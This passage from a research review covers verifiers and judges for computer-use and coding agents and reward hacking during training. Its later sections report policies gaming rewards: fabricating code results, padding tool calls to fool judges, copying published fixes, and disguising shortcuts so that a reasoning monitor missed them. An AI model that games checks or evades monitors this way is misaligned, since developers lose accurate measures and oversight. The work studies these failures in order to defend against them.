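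About 70% of the hard attempts failed, so a judge that always answered "failure" would match the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8. That judge would be useless because it would never accept a successful attempt, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 69.8% of the successful attempts.

The judges' main weakness is that they accept failures as successes, which Lù and colleagues had found a year earlier with older models. Across all judges, wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes by three to one, and two-thirds of all errors were unfinished tasks that a judge accepted as complete. The judges relied heavily on the agent's text. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's thoughts and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Removing only the thoughts lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

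The number of screenshots mattered much less. Accuracy varied by two or three points, without a clear trend, when the judges saw between one and 16 of the last screenshots. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Universal Verifier's careful selection of screenshots, because Sun and colleagues added screenshots from the end of the session instead of searching the whole recording for relevant ones. Rosset and colleagues didn't test their selection method separately from the rubrics and the other steps, so its contribution remains uncertain.

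Averages also hide changes in individual labels. When the same judge was run twice on the same input, with some randomness, 6–9% of its verdicts changed. Combining judges helped little because they tended to fail on the same trajectories. A majority vote of the best three was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge.

### OS-Shepherd, trained on the judges' agreement

Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd, a learned verifier, to replace the expensive judges. They had strong prompted judges score a separate collection of trajectories and kept the ones on which the judges were nearly unanimous, about 85%. They fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on 96,600 of these examples, including a judge's written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to make the models accept fewer failed trajectories.

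Training made the smaller model much better at catching failures, as the table shows. It also made the model stricter, so the share of successes it accepted fell from 98.9% to 86.6%. The larger model was no more accurate on the full set and only slightly better on the hard set.

Agreement among judges doesn't remove the mistakes they share, as with the majority-vote reference answers in mathematics. If an agent's false claim of success fools every judge, the trajectory enters the training data as a success. OS-Shepherd still learned to reject many failures that its untrained version accepted, but it remained less accurate than the best prompted judges.

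OS-Shepherd-9B's advantage is its low cost. At May 2026 prices, judging the 1,019 trajectories once cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8, $45 with GPT-5.5 and $1.36 with OS-Shepherd-9B. Sun and colleagues consider a modest reinforcement-learning run with 200 updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks. The 51,200 verdicts would cost about $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. At 47 minutes per label, people would need about 40,000 hours.

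### Checking the machine itself

Neither a person nor a model can recover evidence that the recording doesn't contain. If the computer is still in the state in which the agent left it, however, a verifier can open the saved file or look up the setting. Programmed end-state checks do this with code written for each task. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, describe a prompted verifier called VAGEN that decides for itself what to inspect. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 and proceeds from cheap evidence to expensive evidence:

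1. It reads the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, and stops if they settle the matter.
2. If not, it calls up earlier screenshots.
3. If these aren't enough, it runs commands or short programs, or operates the computer with mouse and keyboard.

VAGEN can, for instance, open a shop's order page to verify that an agent has bought a book. The summary in the first step leaves out the agent's plans and analysis, which may contain mistakes. Including the plans and analysis lowered VAGEN's accuracy by 2.2 points on attempts by a weak agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but by only 0.3 points on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

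Cui and colleagues had both agents attempt 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified and had people judge the results. All the verifiers in the table are prompted and use the same model.

| Verifier | Evidence | Claude's attempts | UI-TARS's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Last screenshot | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| ZeroGUI | Last 15 screenshots | 83.7% | 86.7% |
| FullTrajEval | Last 15 screenshots and all actions | 84.7% | 85.3% |
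| ProRe | Recording and inspection | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| VAGEN | Recording and inspection | 92.9% | 93.4% |

VAGEN scores 92.9%, compared with 84.7% for the best verifier that only reads the recording. It beats the best earlier method, ProRe, which already inspected the computer, by 5.6 points.

VAGEN also took fewer steps than ProRe to verify each of Claude's attempts, averaging 17.4 compared with 25.2, and processed half as many images. The attempts themselves averaged 28.5 steps. ZeroGUI, which processes the recording once, generated about a third less text than VAGEN but processed slightly more images.

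The human verdicts also show that the benchmark's test scripts are stricter than people. VAGEN's verdicts matched the human ones on 92.9% of Claude's attempts but matched the scripts' results on only 83.1%. The published precision and recall figures imply that people judged about 66% of Claude's attempts successful, while the scripts passed about 56%. For UI-TARS, they imply about 31% for people and 22% for the scripts. A verifier that always matched human judgement would therefore match the scripts on at most about 90% of attempts.

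When Cui and colleagues used VAGEN as the reward in reinforcement learning, UI-TARS's success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3%, compared with 30.5% when they used ProRe. The training used 6,000 tasks with 16 attempts each, so one pass through the tasks requires 96,000 inspections by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or a similar model.

### The risk of changing what the verifier inspects

A verifier that can click can also change the evidence it is judging. It might close a dialog box, save a file that the agent left unsaved, or complete a step that the agent forgot, and the finished task would then look like the agent's success.

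Cui and colleagues found that most checks only require reading. To get several verdicts on one attempt, they barred VAGEN from writing or deleting files or changing settings, and ran the checks one after another on the same machine. A majority vote of these runs was more accurate than a single run. Voting still helped without the restriction, so VAGEN seldom seems to have damaged the evidence. The alternatives are to restore a saved copy of the machine before every check, which takes time and storage, or to repeat the agent's actions, which may not lead to the same state.

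These problems also make it hard to train such a verifier. GRPO compares several attempts that start from the same state. An agent can start each attempt from a saved copy of that state, but the verifier starts from the state the agent leaves behind, which the verifier's first inspection may alter. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains its verifier on a single inspection of each agent attempt.

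### VeriCUA, which learns what to check

VeriCUA splits verification between two models. A trained model, the Judge, lists the conditions for success and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If any are unresolved and none is violated, the Judge can send them to a second model, the Probe, which inspects the computer and reports back. The Judge can do this at most twice. The Probe is instructed not to complete or repair the task, and its parameters stay fixed during training.

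The notes task from the start of this section shows what the Judge has to learn. GPT-5.4, prompted to act as the Judge, requested a comparison of every slide, and the Probe scrolled through the presentation without reaching a conclusion. The trained Judge requested a slide with no notes. The Probe found one, which showed that the attempt had failed, so the Judge could stop.

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the Judge on inspections by a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, keeping those whose verdict matched OSWorld's programmed check. They then used reinforcement learning on new attempts, again with the programmed checks as labels. A program recorded each label before the Probe touched the machine. The reward depends on whether the verdict was right and whether the Judge used the Probe:

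| Verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Highest reward | Lower reward |
| Wrong | Larger penalty | Smaller penalty |

A Judge that never reaches a verdict gets the lowest reward. The Judge thus learns to decide immediately if the recording is sufficient and to inspect otherwise. Since there is only one inspection per attempt, training compares each reward with the average over a batch of different attempts.

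The researchers trained the Judge only on desktop tasks from OSWorld, then tested it on desktop tasks from OSWorld, phone tasks from MobileWorld and web tasks from WebArena-Verified. The table shows the Judge's agreement with the benchmarks' programmed checks.

| Judge | Type | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Prompted | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
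| Kimi-K2.6 | Prompted | 75.9% | 74.0% | 59.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Prompted | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Trained | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.6, 1B | Prompted | 52.3% | 58.8% | 40.5% | 50.5% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.6, 1B | Trained | 77.1% | 75.5% | 62.3% | 71.6% |

Training helped most where the original model was weakest. The smallest Judge gained 21 points on average and outperformed every prompted Judge. The 4-billion-parameter Judge gained 4.5 points, but little of that came from the web tasks, where the difference was about one trajectory in 100. On the desktop tasks, it only matched GPT-5.4. It used 48–60% fewer Probe tokens, depending on the benchmark, than a version of GPT-5.4 that also received worked examples. This figure excludes the Judge's own tokens.

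The same experiments suggest that inspection needs either training or a strong model. When Wang and colleagues ran VAGEN with the small Qwen model instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, it agreed with OSWorld's checks on 65.3% of attempts. ZeroGUI, which only reads screenshots, agreed on 71.5% with the same Qwen model and a majority vote of four verdicts.

VeriCUA's labels took little work to produce because OSWorld's developers had already written the checks, but the Judge also learns the checks' mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested only on attempts whose outcome stayed the same when they repeated the agent's actions six times. This filter doesn't remove wrong labels from a check that is consistently too strict, and it leaves out the attempts that are hardest to reproduce, which a verifier in real use would still have to judge.

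Training an agent with VeriCUA as the reward increased the share of tasks the agent solved at least once in four tries by 3.2 percentage points, or nine tasks out of 280. Four of the nine came from the 74 tasks that involve several applications, which the agent had not practised.

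## What happens when an agent is trained against its verifier

A verifier's measured accuracy applies only to attempts like the ones used to measure it. During reinforcement learning, the policy starts to make attempts unlike those, and wrong attempts that the verifier accepts can become more common.

Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts at a hard task. Two are correct, and ten use a shortcut that doesn't solve the task. The verifier always accepts both kinds and rejects the other 988 attempts, so it is 99% accurate. If training raises the probability of all accepted attempts by the same factor until no others remain, ten of every twelve attempts will use the shortcut, and the same verifier will be 17% accurate. On an easier task with 300 correct attempts and ten shortcuts, the policy would end up correct 97% of the time. A shortcut that works on many tasks is more dangerous, because the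 policy can learn it on hard tasks and then use it on easy ones.

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 software tasks whose tests had known loopholes. Early in training, exploitation of the loopholes emerged 2.4 times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

### Which errors a policy exploits

A verifier's initial error rate is a poor predictor of what happens in training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimal numbers. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could build flaws into the verifier and still measure the models' true accuracy.

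| Flaw in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accepts or rejects some answers at random | Rises more slowly to about the same level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rises more slowly to about the same level |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing the word "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing the word "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

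During training, a policy can learn to trigger a verifier's consistent errors but not its random ones, so the rate of random errors stays the same. When the verifier accepted nearly correct answers, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps, so almost every attempt earned the reward and learning stalled. Two words that triggered false positives had different effects because of the habits that came with them. The model added "Certainly" to otherwise sound arithmetic, but with "python" it learned to write code it couldn't run and then make up the result. Accuracy could collapse even when the verifier had accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

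Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found similar differences on a task closer to software. Their 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that decided the outcome. Training on an exact score raised the model's true score from 0.73 to 0.87. One flawed verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize extra ones. The model learned to name too many features, and its score from this verifier reached 0.94 while its true score fell to 0.67. Another verifier checked only the decision itself. The model nearly always got this right, so it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Training with a language model as the judge did no harm.

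Before training, the researchers measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score explanations too high or too low. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted the kind of failure but didn't reliably predict how much damage it would do.

### Learned verifiers that stay fixed

A learned verifier's errors are harder to list in advance, but a policy can learn to exploit them too. In *Cooper* (2025), a policy trained on mathematics with a fixed reward model fell from 58% to below 52% accuracy on MATH500 around step 120, while its training reward rose nearly to the maximum. When the researchers updated the reward model alongside the policy, accuracy ended at 58.05%. Fixed rule-based rewards also gave steady improvement.

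*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case on Game24, a number puzzle. When the policy was trained against a fixed critic, its true success rate on the training batch fell from 78% to 0% as the critic's scores rose. Better pre-training of the critic didn't prevent this, but refitting it after every step did. The method adjusts the policy directly along the critic's gradient, which probably makes the critic's errors easier to find than in GRPO.

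Tool-using agents have also learned to exploit prompted judges. *Gaia2* (2026) describes a benchmark for such agents and reports that an agent trained with the benchmark's verifier as its reward filled its tool calls with increasingly complex text until the judge accepted wrong results. Adding a style check stopped this. *SWE-RM* also reports a training run that collapsed when the reward came from a verifier that had been good at choosing among attempts.

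### A monitor for shortcuts in software repair

Tests check an agent's final code, so they don't show whether the agent fixed a bug itself or found someone else's fix. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen team tried to prevent agents from using existing fixes. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and turned off network access for tasks that didn't need it, but a model called Qwen-Turbo still retrieved a published solution in 4.3% of its attempts at training tasks. Of these attempts, 72.3% passed the tests, compared with 60.0% of all attempts. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed less often than average, so the earlier precautions seem to have removed most of the benefit of tampering.

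The team then added a monitor that examines the whole trajectory, including the agent's commands, network access and edits. If the trajectory matches a known type of shortcut, the monitor reduces the reward. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent searches new trajectories for other shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor's list.

| Benchmark | Clean passes: unmonitored | Clean passes: monitored | Flagged passes: unmonitored | Flagged passes: monitored | All passes: unmonitored | All passes: monitored |
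|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% | 65.0% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 77.8% | 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% | 66.3% | 23.8% | 0.8% | 74.5% | 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% | 50.3% | 20.6% | 0.1% | 54.0% | 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22% | 60.53% | 28.57% | 0.56% | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A pass is clean if the monitor doesn't flag it. The last two columns add clean and flagged passes, and the monitored model did worse when judged by the tests alone. A developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model that used shortcuts for two-fifths of its passes.

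The same monitor determines the training penalty and which passes count as "clean", so these figures can't show how much of the improvement is real. A policy can get more clean passes by repairing more bugs itself or by using shortcuts that the monitor misses. The unmonitored model may also have been able to repair some of the bugs whose solutions it looked up, in which case 40.22% understates its ability.

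Policies sometimes learn to evade a monitor. Lu and colleagues tried penalising attempts that a 32-billion-parameter model judged to be cheating after reading the policy's reasoning and code. The policy learned to describe its shortcuts as ordinary engineering, and after step 67 the monitor caught fewer than 1% of them. The policy did not learn to evade a penalty based on how the code behaved when it ran. The Qwen team's monitor reads logged actions, which are harder to disguise than explanations. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring attempts a second time with several verifiers that the policy was never trained against. For software agents, this would give an estimate of how many attempts pass without cheating that doesn't depend on the training monitor.

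### Judging a web page by using it

The Qwen team also trained models to write web pages, which can run without errors and still look bad or have buttons that do nothing. Its first judges were language models that scored the source code and screenshots against about 26 criteria per task. Their average scores ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but the judges agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual comparisons. Reinforcement learning depends on comparisons between single attempts, so a judge's ability to rank models is weak evidence that it will give good rewards.

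When the team used such judges as the reward, the policy learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its scores. The team then built a judge that operates the page. One model plans the clicks, scrolls and form entries, a browser carries them out, and another model scores a recording of the results. With this judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

*The Verification Horizon* attributes the difference to a reward based on the page's behavior instead of its source code. This can't be the whole explanation, because the new judge also reads the source code. Perhaps extra code no longer raised the reward once the judge could see that a button did nothing.

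In a separate experiment, the team used the new judge to choose the best of four pages for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised a model's score from 78 to 84 in a human evaluation, which is better evidence than a higher score from the judge. But the published comparison is with the model before fine-tuning, so some or all of the gain may have come from more training rather than the judge's choices.

### An evaluator for whole programs

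When an agent had to write a complete program from a description, the team used a second agent to evaluate the program. The evaluator turns the description into a checklist, inspects the code, writes and runs its own tests, and gives an overall score. The team compared these scores with results from the original projects' tests on 104 tasks, with up to four programs per task.

Early versions of the evaluator often read the code without running it. Others tested single functions and missed that the program didn't start. Some repaired the code before scoring it or excused failed tests. Over four versions of the instructions, the share of tasks on which the evaluator picked the program with the best test score rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fifth version with more detailed rules lowered it to 59.6%.

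The best evaluator for choosing one program was not always the best for filtering data. Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best program on 67.3% of tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 54.5%, but the programs that DeepSeek rated at least 8 had a slightly higher average test score than those Qwen rated at least 8 (0.611 compared with 0.595).

The team then used an evaluator to select training data for Qwen 3.6 Turbo, which scored 11.4 before fine-tuning:

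| Training data | Number of trajectories | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.6 |
| Rated at least 8 by the evaluator | 9,139 | 23.5 |
| Everything | 19,050 | 24.8 |

Filtering added 1.9 points for the same amount of data. Using all the data worked better still but required more training. The evaluator filtered the data only once, and no policy learned from its scores over repeated rounds, so the result doesn't show whether the evaluator would stay reliable under reinforcement learning.

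### Leaky tests that did little harm

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) reports an experiment in which a policy could have exploited weak tests but apparently didn't. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python exercises from MBPP, a public benchmark. Five runs used the benchmark's original tests as the reward, about three per exercise. These tests are leaky, meaning that they accept some wrong programs. Another five runs used about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Everything else was the same, and each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them.

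The trained models then attempted 292 new exercises, and Zhang scored their solutions with the larger sets of tests. Models trained on the stronger tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided beforehand to treat a gap below 1.5 points as acceptably small. Both groups improved by about two to three points on new MBPP exercises, so the small gap wasn't due to a general failure to learn.

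The leaky tests rewarded many programs that failed the stronger tests. These false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded attempts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear upward trend. (Zhang also reports 8.82%, which fits the other numbers if it is a share of all attempts, not just rewarded ones.) Training rewards were 8.37 points higher with the leaky tests, but this advantage didn't carry over to new exercises.

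Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives and found that the program was actually wrong in 47.6% of them, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. Most of the others failed the stronger tests because of faults in those tests, invalid inputs, differences in convention or time limits.

A cheap check before training predicted where the false positives would appear. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each exercise and counted how many of those that passed the original tests failed the stronger ones. Two other models, trained in the same way, gave similar results:

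| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the check and false positives in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra share of false positives on exercises the check found leaky | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| False positives that were genuinely wrong | 48% | 45% | 63% |

The share of false positives also stayed flat for Llama, and it fell for DeepSeek. Zhang then retrained both models for 800 steps, with three runs for each kind of test, and again found no increase. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, but the Llama runs had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

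Zhang concludes that training selected for mistakes the models already made instead of teaching them to exploit the tests. The untrained models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs on most of the exercises where false positives recurred. In the largest group of false positives, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different, so the model hadn't converged on one trick for passing the tests.

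The average could hide worse performance on particular exercises. On new exercises whose original tests were leaky, the Qwen model did 1.6 points worse after training on leaky tests, but the DeepSeek model did 1.4 points better. Zhang treats both results as exploratory.

### Why the results differ

The two experiments differ most in what the policy could do. Zhang's models wrote a short program and submitted it, while the Qwen team's agent could search files and, on some tasks, the internet. The agent could therefore learn a general strategy that worked on many tasks, such as looking for a published solution. The leaky MBPP tests only rewarded particular mistakes on particular exercises. A program that mishandles an empty list may pass one exercise's tests, but the same mistake usually earns no reward on others.

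The experiments also measure different kinds of false positive. A published fix that an agent copies is usually correct, so it would also pass the tests that Zhang's method adds. The Qwen team's monitor wouldn't catch an honest but incorrect attempt that passes weak tests.

Model size and length of training may also matter, but they can't be the whole explanation. Egashira and colleagues' smaller model had only 1.7 billion parameters, yet it learned exploits that worked on every problem. Lu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model began exploiting loopholes on a large scale at step 72 of 160, and did so in 66% of its attempts over the last ten steps. But that model had a head start, because the researchers had first fine-tuned it on 3,000 examples of exploiting loopholes and 8,000 honest attempts.

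Lu and colleagues also ran an experiment more like Zhang's. They took 32 tasks on which the policy couldn't alter the tests or read the answers, and left only two or three test cases for each. On average over 60 steps, 22.3% of attempts passed without solving the task, for example with a formula that worked for the small numbers in the tests but not for larger ones. Adding tests during training reduced this to 2.1%. Because the 22.3% is an average, it doesn't contradict Zhang's finding that the share stayed flat.

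A direct experiment would be to train the same model twice on the same tasks, once with access to a shortcut that works on every task and once with only weak tests. If access to the shortcut is the main cause of exploitation, exploitation should grow only in the first run.

### Must verifier and policy develop together?

The Qwen team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", and therefore recommends updating the verifier throughout training. This conclusion applies to rewards that are proxies for what users want, as nearly all rewards for software are. It can't apply to an exact reward, which has no errors to exploit. Arunkumar and colleagues' model improved when trained with an exact reward, and rule-based rewards for mathematics worked steadily in *Cooper*.

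The team supports the claim partly with the general arguments that a measure tends to become less reliable once someone optimises for it, and that, by Rice's theorem, no program can determine for every possible program whether it behaves as intended. But the theorem doesn't show that a particular verifier will fail on a particular set of tasks during a limited training run. The argument about optimisation explains why errors are a risk, but in Zhang's experiment a policy trained on a faulty reward for hundreds of steps without exploiting it more.

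The team's own experiments don't test whether the verifier needs to be updated during training. The team updated the software monitor but doesn't compare it with one left unchanged. The judge that operated web pages held up during training, and the team doesn't describe updating it. For programs written from a description, *The Verification Horizon* lists developing the evaluator and the policy together as future work.

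Other experiments do compare fixed verifiers with updated ones. Updating the verifier prevented the collapses on MATH500 and Game24. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a fixed verifier made more and more errors as the policy improved, while training the verifier and policy together reduced those errors and gave better results on five benchmarks. These experiments used learned verifiers, so they support updating such verifiers more strongly than they support the claim about every fixed reward.

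The most direct evidence for software comes from Lu and colleagues, who compared fixed defences with test repairs made during training. In their method, an attempt that exploits a test keeps its reward, but another model repairs the test for later attempts. A repair takes effect only if the task stays the same, the exploit now fails and a known good solution still passes. The success rates below count only genuine solutions and come from eight attempts at each of 120 new tasks.

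| Defence | Changes during training | Attempts that exploited the tests in training | At least one genuine solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Penalty based on reasoning and code | No | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Penalty based on how the code runs | No | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Tests repaired once, task by task | No | 37.2% | 20.8% |
| Tests repaired once, with repairs copied to similar tasks | No | 0.05% | 41.7% |
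| Tests repaired during training, with repairs copied | Yes | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Two fixed defences almost eliminated exploitation, so the verifier didn't have to change to remain useful for these 160 steps. Repairing tests during training still gave the best success rate. It led to ten more solved tasks than the fixed penalty based on running code, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. It led to six more than copying repairs once at the start, which is weaker evidence of an advantage. The experiment can't show what would happen if the policy kept improving for much longer.

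When repairs began mattered more than how quickly each one took effect. Repairs that took effect 20 steps late worked almost as well as immediate ones. But in one test, Lu and colleagues started repairs only after a policy had learned to exploit the tests. The policy stopped exploiting the training tasks within two steps, but it still exploited the unrepaired tests in 86% of its attempts at new tasks.

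Updating a verifier can introduce new errors. If one model serves as both policy and verifier, training can raise its reward by making it a more lenient judge instead of a better problem solver. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) counters this by continuing to train the verifier on examples with known labels and penalising it for accepting too much. A developer who updates a verifier therefore needs reliable labels, including some for the new kinds of attempts the policy has learned to make.
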